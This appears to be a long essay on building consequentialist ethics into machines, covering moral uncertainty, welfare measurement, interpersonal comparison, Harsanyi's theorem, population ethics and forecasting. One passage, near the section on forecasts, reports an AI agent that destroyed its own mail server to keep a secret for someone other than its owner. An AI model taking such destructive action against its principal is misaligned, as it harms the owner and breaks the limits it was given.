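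Arvan makes a good case that no definition will match everyone's judgments, but not that every definition is equally bad. A crude definition of friendship does limited harm in a robot that only schedules outings. Several of his illustrations also come from films, which can show that a failure is conceivable but not how likely it is. He also discusses a real program, GenEth, a later system by the Andersons that generalises from ethicists' verdicts. It agreed with five ethicists on 88% of 24 questions. Arvan objects that the questions were easy (one involved a driver heading for a bale of hay) and that even 99% agreement would be unacceptable if the remaining 1% included an atrocity. Designers should judge definitions the same way, by how bad their worst errors are as well as by how often they give the right answer.

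Arvan proposes machines that imagine possible pasts and futures from different people's perspectives and keep to the range of meanings that the moral community negotiates and renegotiates. That would let people correct a bad definition, but it would also make the robot's definition of friendship depend on who takes part in the negotiation.

### Exchange rates, and goods without one

Suppose the robot can play cards with Ada or give her an astronomy lesson. Cards would give her 5 units of pleasure and no knowledge. The lesson would give her 2 units of pleasure and 4 of knowledge. If w is the value of a unit of knowledge relative to a unit of pleasure, cards score 5 and the lesson scores 2 + 4w. The lesson scores higher than cards at w = 1 (6 to 5) and lower at w = 0.5 (4 to 5). The choice changes at w = 0.75, and the designer cannot work out from facts about Ada or astronomy whether w is above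 or below that figure.

If the other good were virtue, Ross's ranking would remove the need for an exchange rate. A program would first compare two actions by the virtue they would produce, and consider pleasure only in a tie. But if it used precise forecasts, ties would be rare, and pleasure would hardly ever affect what it did.

Some consequentialists hold that certain goods are incommensurable, meaning here that neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose you can't say whether the cards or the lesson would be better for Ada. If they were equal, adding one enjoyable minute to the card game would make it better than the lesson. Usually it wouldn't, which suggests that they weren't equal.

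A designer could represent this by giving w a range, say from 0.5 to 1. The lesson then scores anywhere from 4 to 6, and the program can't rank it against cards at 5. Which options are right now depends on how act utilitarianism is stated. Both are right if an act only needs to have no better alternative, but if it must be at least as good as every alternative, as in T(a) ≥ T(b), neither is right and the robot faces a dilemma with no solution.

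The first version is easier to act on, but it needs a safeguard. Suppose the robot plans to play cards (worth 5) and is allowed to switch to the lesson, since neither is better. It can then switch again, to a shorter card game worth 4.5, which it also can't rank against the lesson. It has now exchanged a card game for a worse one, though it judged neither switch to be for the worse. It could avoid this by remembering the options it had turned down, or by asking Ada at the start which she would rather do.

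### When the whole differs from the sum

Even with a precise exchange rate between goods, adding them up may give the wrong answer. Under Moore's principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal, or even be proportional to, the sum of the values of its parts. He gives the example of hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. The emotion it arouses would be worth little without any awareness of the notes or melodies, and that awareness would be worth little without the emotion, but together they are very valuable. If you felt the same emotion towards something ugly, the result could be positively bad.

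Suppose the emotion and the awareness are each worth 0 on their own, but the combination is worth 10. No weights can produce this result, because any weighted sum of two zeros is zero. Moore thought hedonists had overlooked this possibility. Even if every good experience includes pleasure and would be worthless without it, the other parts may account for much of the value.

True belief can also change the value of a whole. If Ada grows fond of a character in a novel without believing he exists, Moore would find nothing wrong with her enjoyment. If the robot convinces her that the character is a real man who writes to her, Moore would value her affection less than her affection for the fictional character, even if the feeling were identical. Moore would value it more if the man were real. A program that scored affection and true belief separately would miss how much true belief changes the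 value of affection.

A designer could still compute value despite organic unities by giving each combination of goods its own score. But if a program recorded only whether each of Frankena's eighteen entries was present or absent, the designer would have 262,125 combinations of two or more to consider. Most would probably need no adjustment to the sum of their parts, but someone would have to decide which ones did. The isolation test can't shorten this work, because the value of a good on its own doesn't determine what it contributes alongside others. The alternative is to rank whole outcomes without adding up their parts, which gives up the arithmetic that attracted machine builders to the theory.

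### Weights and credences

So far the designer has been choosing numbers within one theory, but she may also doubt whether the theory is right. Philosophers call this doubt moral uncertainty, and it differs from uncertainty about facts, such as whether Ada will enjoy the lesson. A weight of 0.5 on knowledge means a unit of knowledge is worth half as much as a unit of pleasure, whereas a credence of 0.5 in the list view means she thinks the view is as likely to be true as false.

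*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes the most influential proposal for acting under such doubt, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is its score according to a particular theory. The agent multiplies each theory's score by its credence in that theory and adds up the results:

EC(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + …

Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.6 in hedonism and 0.4 in a list view that values knowledge and pleasure equally. Hedonism scores cards at 5 and the lesson at 2, while the list view scores cards at 5 and the lesson at 6. Cards have an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and the lesson has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, so the robot should play cards. If her credence in the list view rose to 0.8, the lesson would have the higher expected choiceworthiness, at 5.2 to 5.

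Someone who was certain that a unit of knowledge is worth 0.4 units of pleasure, or 0.8, would get the same totals. But the designer should revise her credence when she hears a good argument for hedonism, while someone who was certain of the weight would see no need to change it. The two can also choose differently under other decision rules. If the robot followed whichever theory had the higher credence, a credence of 0.6 in hedonism would lead it to play cards however much Ada could learn from the lesson. Someone who gave knowledge a weight of 0.4 would choose the lesson if it taught Ada enough.

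The formula works only if the theories use the same units. If we multiply all the list view's scores by ten, its ranking of the options and the ratios between their scores stay the same. But at a credence of 0.4, cards now score 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23 and the lesson scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 60 = 25.2, so the robot gives the lesson. For hedonism and a list that includes pleasure, one could argue that a unit of pleasure should count the same in both. Utilitarianism and a theory of duties that forbids lying have no such shared unit.

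One theory can also dominate the others by assigning extreme values. Suppose a theory with a credence of only 0.01 scores a harmless lie at −1,000, and all the others score it at +5. The lie's expected choiceworthiness is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05, so the unlikely theory determines the result. If it scored lying at minus infinity, any credence above zero would be enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* criticises the formula as a foundation for decisions and proposes alternatives that aren't fanatical in this way. A small chance of doing something terrible should still affect the decision, but the formula lets a theory gain influence just by using bigger numbers.

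### Letting theories vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built these ideas into programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Each moral theory supplied its own reward, and the programs controlled an agent in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. To avoid comparing units across theories, Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on the credence given to it and not on the size of its rewards.

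Under their first method, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a separate learner, and every learner gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions during the episode. The program multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. With a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people the trolley threatened, because each learner used its whole budget on the action its theory ranked highest. With two trolley problems in a row, the learners sometimes saved votes for the second, in which more might be at stake.

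Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit X people. The theories scored the options as follows, with the duty-based theory counting only harm that the agent causes:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
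| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is close to the best option under utilitarianism when X is large, and it avoids the worst option under the other theory, though it is not the best under either. Nash voting almost never chose it.

Their second method, variance voting, did. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread, multiplies them by the credences and adds them up. If we treat the case as a single choice with X = 10 and equal credences, diverting scores about 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the spread over all the situations the agent might meet, so a theory had more influence when more was at stake according to that theory.

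However, an option that nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that the utilitarian theory scored at −300 and the duty-based theory at −10. It was never the best action under either theory, but it widened the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and X victims shrank almost to nothing, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley. Deleting the doomsday option would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to generalise that fix. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why a problem like this was likely. No voting rule that works without chance can always respect unanimous preferences and always ignore irrelevant options, unless it lets one voter dictate the result.

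The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliament in 2009, in which each theory would send delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates would bargain, conceding on issues that mattered little to their theory in return for support on issues that mattered a lot. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment with some of these features, in which AI agents debate how to allocate resources in a clinical scenario. One agent argues from an assigned framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, against a second agent that has none. This can show how each framework affects the bargain, but it isn't a parliament, because each debate includes only one assigned framework and the frameworks have no credences.

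### Later attempts

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores for their trolley cases by hand. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) applies expected choiceworthiness to AI models that label actions under different theories. Such a model outputs a probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities do not by themselves provide a common scale of wrongness, because a 0.9 probability that lying is wrong does not measure how wrong it is. For theories that only rank actions, the proposal therefore uses the model's outputs only to rank the actions.

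*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives theories ranks as well, so that a planner can put some ahead of others. In its test case, Hal needs insulin and could steal Carla's. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. When the two theories have equal rank, the planner chooses theft because Hal's life is in greater danger, but it also reports that the case is a dilemma. Ranks avoid the need for a common unit between levels, but they are designed to let the top theory override those below it. Adding moral considerations also tended to slow the planner.

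*Accounting for Context* (2026) treats credences as the shares of a group that support using each theory. It argues that a machine should adjust these credences to its circumstances because, for example, consequentialist theories do badly when resources are limited. This is sensible if a credence measures how suitable a theory is as a decision procedure. But if it measures how likely the theory is to be true, having less time to calculate is no reason to lower it. Popular support is different from both suitability and truth, since most people in a group could be wrong.

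Researchers have also trained language models to reason from a chosen theory. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based reasoning. The reward depended partly on keywords, so according to the paper it might not fully capture moral nuance. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model argued about dilemmas from assigned frameworks, then judged its arguments against each other to set its own reward. This kind of training can make a model's decisions more consistent without improving its moral judgment on separate tests.

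## Whose welfare counts, and how it is measured and added

Even a designer who was certain that only pleasure counts would have to decide what Jeremy's numbers stand for. The user enters +2 for Ada's outing and +1 for Ben's mended chair, and the program multiplies and adds those figures as if they were metres or kilograms. Whether that makes sense depends on what kind of scale the figures are on.

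### What the numbers on a scale mean

In the 1930s, a 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and never agreed. Stevens (1946), a psychologist whose loudness scale the committee had argued over, responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by sorting scales according to how far you can change the numbers without changing what they represent.

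On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Geologists rank minerals by hardness, and any other numbers that kept the ranking would do as well. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero and unit are conventions. 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. A ratio scale has a true zero, so only its unit is a convention. Six days is twice as long as three, whether you count in days or hours. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes the test Stevens drew from this, which is that we should rely only on results that hold in both inches and centimetres, since the two are equally legitimate.

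Jeremy's result fails the test if its labels are ordinal. Suppose +2 means "very pleasant" and +1 means "pleasant". Changing "very pleasant" to +3 keeps the order, but the outing now scores 3 × 1 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 2.2 against 1.5 for the repair, so the robot should take Ada out. Any value above about 2.2 for "very pleasant" has the same effect.

The formula needs a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero as well as equal steps. That zero is presumably a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If we move Ben's zero so that all his intensities fall by half a point, the outing scores 1.8 − 0.75 = 1.05 and the repair scores 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the outing wins again. This happens because the formula multiplies intensity by duration, so the shift lowers Ben's score more over three days than over one. A fuller calculation could use an interval scale if it scored every hour of the same three days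 under both options, since the shift would then lower both totals equally. But this wouldn't work if an action changed how long someone lived.

Stevens thought that ratio scales of psychological magnitudes were rare but possible. Researchers had, for example, asked listeners to judge the ratio between the loudness of two tones. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, quoted on the web page *interpersonal comparisons*, judged his own happiness in a similar way. He was sure that he was at least three times happier than in his thirties, but not whether the figure was 3.5 or 4.3. Stevens also allowed that psychologists often get useful results by averaging ordinal scores, though the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. That error may be tolerable in a survey of thousands of people, but even a small error could change the result when two afternoons differ by only 0.2.

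### Comparing one person with another

Separate ratio scales for Ada and Ben still leave the size of each person's unit open. If we count Ada's units double, the outing scores 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1 and the repair scores 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. This changes nothing about Ada taken alone, because her feelings keep the same proportions to one another. The robot's choice depends on an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains or loses more than another.

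Such comparisons can concern levels or differences. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of someone wondering which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. This is a comparison of differences, because it concerns how much each friend would gain. Utilitarians need this kind of comparison, and don't have to know which friend is happier to begin with.

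Bentham himself had doubts about adding different people's happiness. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that one might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears. We can add apples to pears if we use a common measure, such as weight, but the economist Lionel Robbins denied that science has such a measure for satisfaction.

Robbins (1932), in *Significance of Economic Science*, attacked a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so moving money from rich to poor should increase total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that each person values extra pounds less, but not that we can use this to compare two different people. We can find out whether A prefers one thing to another by asking A or watching what A does, but no test will settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000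 than B gets from £2,000. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and neither of them can look into the other's mind. Robbins imagined someone claiming that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one. We could call this hateful, he wrote, but we couldn't show that it was false. He thought economists should admit that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was a convention.

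Harsanyi replied that we can imagine changing places. To judge how much Ben would enjoy a mended chair, Ada should ask how much she would enjoy it if she had his genes, upbringing and experience. Harsanyi argued that the same psychological laws determine how everyone's characteristics and circumstances combine to produce satisfaction. We know little about those laws, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but a judgment can be mistaken and still be meaningful. Harsanyi also imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being each person affected. She values the outing at half of 1.3 and the repair at half of 1.5, so she ranks them in the same order as their sums.

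The weakness is that even laws predicting everything Ben will say and do might not determine how large his satisfaction is compared with Ada's. Observers may also disagree. If Ada hates staying at home, she may keep that dislike when she imagines being Ben. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* criticises Harsanyi's reliance on this sort of empathetic projection. *Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model* lists, among the disputed parts of his account, the assumption that all observers would end up with the same preferences.

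Another reply is to normalise, which means stretching or shrinking everyone's scale to the same length. If we do this for the two options alone, Ada and Ben each have one full unit at stake and the result is a tie, even if Ada stands to lose a leg and Ben a cup of tea. Setting the ends of each person's scale at the best and worst lives available to them avoids that absurdity, but it assumes that everyone's range is equally wide, which the high-caste man in Robbins's example would deny.

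A third approach is to look for a natural unit of happiness in the biology that people share. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparison using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If each such step counts as one for everybody, we can add them. But Ada might distinguish 20 steps between misery and bliss while Ben distinguishes only 10. She may feel twice as much, or she may just notice finer differences in the same range of feeling. Similar nerves and similar screams are good evidence of similar pain, but we can't tell from them which of these is true.

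Robbins's argument goes too far if it rules out all evidence about other minds, because we would then have no reason to think that Ben feels anything. People's similar bodies and behaviour support rough comparisons of their welfare, but not precise ones. In the robot's original choice, the outing is better if Ada's unit is more than about 1.07 times the size of Ben's, and nobody can compare two people that precisely. If leaving the chair broken would instead give Ben thirty days at −2, the outing would be better only if Ada's unit were over 23 times the size of his, which we could reasonably rule out.

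### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi began his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by conceding that economists' criticism had discredited the naive view of social welfare as a sum of satisfactions that we can measure and compare by intuition. He tried instead to derive the sum from assumptions about risk.

We can use gambles to measure how far apart outcomes are on one person's scale. If a short walk is exactly as good for Ada as an even chance of an outing or an afternoon at home, we can place the walk halfway between the other two. Numbers assigned this way are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They form an interval scale, so their zero and unit are arbitrary. The method works only if the ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, a set of consistency conditions under which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted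 average of the values of its outcomes.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people, with these premises:

1. The ranking of gambles as better or worse overall obeys expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of gambles as better or worse for that person obeys it too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

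It follows that the overall ranking matches a sum of everyone's expected utilities, given a suitable choice of unit for each person. By the third premise, the overall value of a gamble depends only on how good it is for each person. In an even gamble between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities in those outcomes, and by the first premise the gamble's overall value must also be the average of the outcomes' overall values. Overall value must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities, because a curved function would sometimes give the gamble a value other than that average.

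The argument is impressive because none of its premises refers to adding people's welfare together, but the third premise can be disputed. Suppose one coin toss gives Ada and Ben 10 each on heads and 0 each on tails, while another gives Ada 10 and Ben 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each person expects 5 from either toss, so the third premise implies that the tosses are equally good. Someone who thinks equality is good in itself would prefer the first toss, which always leaves Ada and Ben equal. Greaves notes that such a person has a principled reason to reject the premise.

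The three premises don't determine how to weigh Ada's welfare against Ben's. The theorem guarantees that suitable units exist, but if we compare Ada's and Ben's welfare independently, those units might count hers double. Greaves accepts this objection and says that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism. Further theorems add a premise that rules out treating people differently because of who they are. This makes the weights equal, but a machine would still need comparable units to apply them.

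The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that utilities derived from gambles might not measure welfare. If Ben prefers 40 good days for certain to an even chance of 100 or none, the later days may add less to his welfare, or he may just dislike risk. Greaves replies that words such as "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. He could legitimately choose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on it. This is a good defence of Harsanyi, but it implies that a designer has to choose the scale as well as the weights.

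### Scales in practical use

Health economists avoid many of these difficulties by adopting conventions. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year in full health or its equivalent, and being dead counts as 0. To value a year with back pain, an interviewer can use the time trade-off, asking Ada how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the pain. If she answers eight, a year with back pain is worth 0.8, and curing her for ten years gains 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs. Ben's pain is worse and he answers five, so curing him for six years gains 6 × 0.5 = 3 QALYs. A drug that gives Cara four extra years, each worth 0.6, gains 2.4 QALYs. A health service that maximised QALYs and had money for only one treatment would treat Ben.

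The scale has a zero, ratios and a common unit, but the unit is a form of normalisation because it counts a year of full health as 1 for everyone. Ada may have given up only two years because she loves being alive. If so, each year matters more to her than to Ben, and her pain may be as bad as his. The calculation also assumes that people trade years at a constant rate, so that Ada would accept 40 healthy years in place of 50 with the pain.

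A more serious objection is that ten more years of life count as 10 QALYs for a healthy person but only 6 for someone whose condition has a value of 0.6. Critics say this discriminates against disabled people, who may want to live just as much. QALYs also measure only health, so Ada's outing wouldn't count.

Life-satisfaction surveys cover more by asking people to rate their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Some economists count one point for one year as a unit, and compare policies by how many units they produce. This treats a rise from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 8 to 9, and Ada's 7 as equal to Ben's. When a policy saves lives, the method also needs a neutral level, the score at which a life is exactly as good as no life, and people taking the survey aren't asked where that is. If it is 0, an extra year for someone at 5 gains 5 points, which is more than the 4 gained by raising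 four people by a point each for a year. If it is 2, the extra year gains only 3, which is less.

A robot that acted on such ratings would also give people a reason to distort them. Once Ada noticed that higher ratings got her more outings, she might start exaggerating how much she enjoyed each one.

### Who is on the list

Before using any of these scales, someone has to decide whom to measure. Leaving someone out has the same effect as giving them a weight of 0 in Gips's sum. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, point out that otherwise enlightened philosophers have a long history of presuming that certain classes of people don't count.

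The theory of welfare partly settles whose welfare counts. If pleasure and pain are all that matter, anything that can feel them counts, including the neighbour's dog. Suppose the noise of the repair has an even chance of distressing the dog at −1 for a day. The repair's total then falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the outing has the higher total. This remains true if the dog's welfare gets half weight, or any weight above 0.4.

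A designer might count the dog's distress for less on the grounds that it is milder than a person's would be. That is a claim about intensity, so it belongs in the estimate, where evidence about dogs could correct it. Counting the distress for less simply because it is a dog's conflicts with the utilitarian claim that equal amounts of welfare count equally. However, evidence about intensity gets weaker as nervous systems become less like ours, and animals cannot describe their pain to us as people can to each other.

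Sentience is harder still to judge in machines. A language model trained on human writing can produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any, and its hardware is too unlike a brain for the comparison to show which is true. The robot could multiply its own possible distress by the probability that it is sentient. At one chance in a hundred, a day of carpentry at −1 would count as −0.01 and change nothing for Ada and Ben. But a company running a million such robots would have to count 10,000 units of distress a day. That figure depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate, though leaving machines out also assumes a value for it, zero.

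Nobody doubts that future people will be able to feel, so the question is whether their welfare should count for less because it comes later. Card and Smith allow for discounting later welfare but, like Sidgwick, see no obvious moral reason to do it. If welfare loses 3% of its value each year, one life now counts for as much as 21 lives a century from now. Card and Smith suggest that we may have a greater responsibility to people who aren't yet born, since those people can't argue for their own interests.

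### Total and average welfare

Some actions also affect how many people there will be. For a fixed number of people, maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare come to the same thing, because the average is the total divided by a constant. Harsanyi thought the two definitions equivalent for most purposes other than population policy. They part when the number changes:

| Population | Welfare each | Total | Average | Total if the neutral level is 4 |
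|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 8 | 80 | 8 | 40 |
| 20 people | 5 | 100 | 5 | 20 |

The total view favours the larger population and the average view favours the smaller one. The last column assumes that a life at 4 on this scale is neither good nor bad for the person living it, which makes everyone's welfare 4 lower. The total view then favours the smaller population too. The average view's ranking doesn't change, because both averages fall by 4. So the total view needs a true zero unless the same people will exist whatever we do.

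Act utilitarianism, as usually defined, ranks outcomes by total welfare. The best-known difficulty with using the total is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living has a higher total, so it counts as better. For example, ten people with a welfare of 8 each have a total of 80, and 801 people at 0.1 each have a total of 80.1.

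The average view avoids this but has results at least as strange. It implies that adding someone with a welfare of 6 to a population averaging 8 makes things worse, even if the newcomer is glad to be alive and nobody else is affected. If everyone is in torment at −10, adding people at −9 counts as an improvement because it raises the average. Some philosophers avoid both views by counting only people who will exist whatever we do. On their view, we have no reason to create happy people, which many find plausible, but also no reason not to create a child who would live in constant agony.

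### Utility monsters and priority for the worse off

Nozick, who invented the experience machine, also imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any resource than people lose by giving it up. If a hundred people would each lose 1 unit by going without dinner, and the monster would gain 10 from every dinner, giving it all the food adds 1,000 − 100 = 900 units. People aren't like this, because they get full and a tenth dinner does them no good. The man from the higher caste is in effect claiming to be like the monster, though to a lesser degree.

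A utilitarian can reply that we fail to imagine the monster's pleasure, because we picture a greedy person at a table instead of a life far better than any human life. This reply has some force, but a more realistic monster is possible. A sentient program that ran a thousand times faster than a brain might experience a thousand days of pleasure in one of our days. Jeremy's duration column doesn't specify whether to count the program's days or ours.

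Normalisation would limit the monster's influence on the total by giving its scale the same length as everyone else's. But if it can suffer ten times as much as Ada, this would treat its worst agony as no worse than hers. The designer therefore cannot always give equal weight both to individuals and to equal amounts of welfare.

Prioritarians change the weights in another way, by adding up what Greaves calls a concave transform of each person's welfare. This is a curve that flattens as welfare rises, such as the square root. Suppose Ada's lifetime welfare is 100 and Ben's is 25, and the robot can raise either hers by 15 or his by 11. An act utilitarian would help Ada. On the square-root view, her gain counts for √115 − √100 = 0.72 and Ben's for √36 − √25 = 1, so the robot should help Ben. These numbers already measure welfare, so this differs from the familiar point that a pound does more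 for a poor person. The prioritarian thinks Ben's smaller gain in welfare matters more because he is worse off.

Priority requires more measurement than utilitarianism does, because the robot has to compare how well off people are as well as how much they gain. If we moved the zero of the welfare scale so that both started 900 points higher, Ada's gain would count for 0.24 and Ben's for 0.18, and the robot should help Ada. The designer must also choose the curve, and the square root doesn't stop every utility monster. If a monster at 10,000 gained 1,000, its gain would still outweigh Ben's fall from 25 to 16 by 4.9 to 1.

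The most extreme form of priority for the worse off is Rawls's maximin principle, which ranks social arrangements by how well off the worst-off people are. If we applied it to the robot's afternoon, and Ada and Ben started equally well off, it would favour the outing, because the outing leaves Ben at −0.5 while the repair leaves Ada at −0.9. But it would also require giving up any benefit to Ada, however large, to prevent the slightest loss to whoever ended up worst off.

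Greaves's argument complicates the dispute, because if "welfare" never had a precise scale, someone who adds up square roots might be giving priority to the worse off or might just be measuring welfare differently. Gambles help to distinguish the two. If the scale is set by what is good for Ada under risk, an even chance of 100 or 0 is better for her than a certain 49, since its expected value is 50. But the gamble's expected square root is 5, while the square root of 49 is 7, so a robot that maximised the expected sum of square roots would choose the certain 49, which is worse for Ada, the only person affected. The robot could instead take the square root of her expected welfare and accept the gamble, but its overall ranking would then violate expected utility theory. By Harsanyi's theorem, every version of the priority view on this scale has to give up one of his premises.

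## Predicting consequences with limited knowledge and time

Even after a designer has settled what welfare is, whose welfare counts and how to add it up, the robot needs forecasts of what each act would cause. So far Ada, Ben or a modeller has supplied them. A robot that makes its own forecasts will sometimes get them wrong. Since T(a) is the total welfare that would in fact result from an act, a reasonable mistake about the future can lead the robot to choose an act that is well-meant but wrong.

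### When a careful act turns out badly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who meets a runaway teenager asking for money to get home. Alice buys the runaway a bus ticket, the bus has a freak accident, and the runaway dies. If rightness depends on actual consequences, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this conclusion but add that nobody should blame her. Others find it absurd and say that rightness depends on the consequences that were likely, or that the agent could foresee, did foresee, or intended.

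These standards also conflict with one another. In a second example, three members of a family each serve rotten meat that makes a child ill. Don doesn't know that rotten meat is dangerous. Bob knows, but fails to notice the rot because he isn't paying attention. Carol notices it, doesn't want to buy more meat, and hopes for the best.

| Which consequences count | Alice | Don | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
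| Actual | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Likely | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Foreseeable by the agent | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Foreseen | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Intended | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a consequentialist constitution that says rightness may depend on any of these. The constitution therefore does not determine whether Alice, Don or Bob acted rightly.

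A machine can't choose an act by its actual consequences, because it doesn't know them when it chooses. It can instead maximise expected value, using its own probabilities. The act with the highest expected value isn't always the one most likely to turn out best, as a 1991 example from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Suppose relief is worth 5, a cure 10 and death −1,000. B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495, so the doctor should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would have a better result. A machine that picked the act most likely to turn out best would pick B or C.

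Actual results are still useful for checking forecasts if there are enough of them. One crash doesn't show that Alice misjudged the risk of bus travel. A robot that gave that crash too much weight would stop sending people by bus and might send them by car, which is usually more dangerous.

Card and Smith object that judging people by what they have reason to believe seems to excuse anyone with a poor model of the world. The worry applies to machines too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports on an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret it was keeping for someone other than its owner, when it could have asked that person to change their password. The agent hadn't predicted that its owner would lose the use of the server too, so by its own forecast, the deletion may have been the best option. Designers therefore need a standard for the agent's forecasts as well as for its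 choice, such as what a competent forecaster would have predicted from the same information.

### How far ahead to look

The original calculation covered only the day of Ada's outing. Suppose the outing also has a 1% chance of starting a friendship worth +2 a day to her for 365 days. That adds 0.01 × 2 × 365 = 7.3, which raises the outing's total from 1.3 to 8.6, while the repair still scores 1.5. The friendship now outweighs every other input. Even if Ben were certain to have a miserable day at −2, the outing would score 1.8 − 2 + 7.3 = 7.1.

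Even a much smaller chance of the friendship could change the choice. A chance of about 1 in 3,650 makes the outing as good a choice as the repair, and nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 3,000 from a chance of 1 in 4,000.

The time horizon matters just as much. If the robot looks only h days ahead, a 1% chance of the friendship adds 0.02h to the outing's score. With a horizon of a week, the outing scores 1.44 and the robot mends the chair, but if the horizon is more than ten days, it takes Ada out.

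A longer horizon helps only if the robot looks for the rare effects of every option, both good and bad. Suppose that leaving the chair broken has a 1% chance of injuring Ben's back and causing him pain at −2 a day for a year. That lowers the expected value of the outing by 7.3, back to 1.3. A user who thought of the friendship but not the injury would get a worse answer than one who thought of neither.

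### Discounting later welfare

Designers can also give consequences less weight the later they occur. One of Card and Smith's formulas multiplies the value of each later step by another factor of γ, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate consequences count, and at γ = 1 all times count equally.

Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.9. Ben's three days of comfort then count as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 days, so the repair's total falls from 1.5 to about 1.27. The outing still scores 1.3 because it lasts only one day. The robot should now take Ada out, even without any chance of a friendship.

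Distant effects are harder to predict, and Card and Smith say this makes discounting hard to avoid in practice, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially and small errors about the present can grow into large ones. But this uncertainty belongs in the probabilities, as with Bentham's propinquity, rather than in a separate discount. If Ada's friendship has a 1% chance of ending each day, it will last about 97 days of the year on average, and it adds 1.9 to the outing instead of 7.3.

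The arithmetic is the same as for a discount factor of 0.99, but the 1% is a forecast about friendships. Records of how long friendships last could correct it, and it wouldn't apply to a back injury. No such record could correct a discount on later welfare as such. (A designer who is unsure what that discount should be faces moral uncertainty.)

### Lenman's cluelessness argument

A year is a short time for a theory that counts everything an act leads to. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this makes consequentialism useless as a guide. He imagined a bandit called Richard, who lived in what is now southern Germany about a century before the birth of Jesus. On a compassionate whim, Richard spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman's argument runs roughly as follows:

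1. Whether an act is right depends on all its consequences, however distant.
2. Many acts affect which people will exist.
3. Those effects spread through later generations, and they are far larger than the effects anyone can foresee.
4. We have no idea whether the unforeseeable effects of an act are better or worse than those of its alternatives.
5. So we have almost no idea which acts are right.

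The second premise covers more than sparing lives. If the robot and Ada delay a driver at a crossing by a minute, a child he conceives that night may be a different child from the one he would otherwise have had, and that child will grow up to delay other people in turn.

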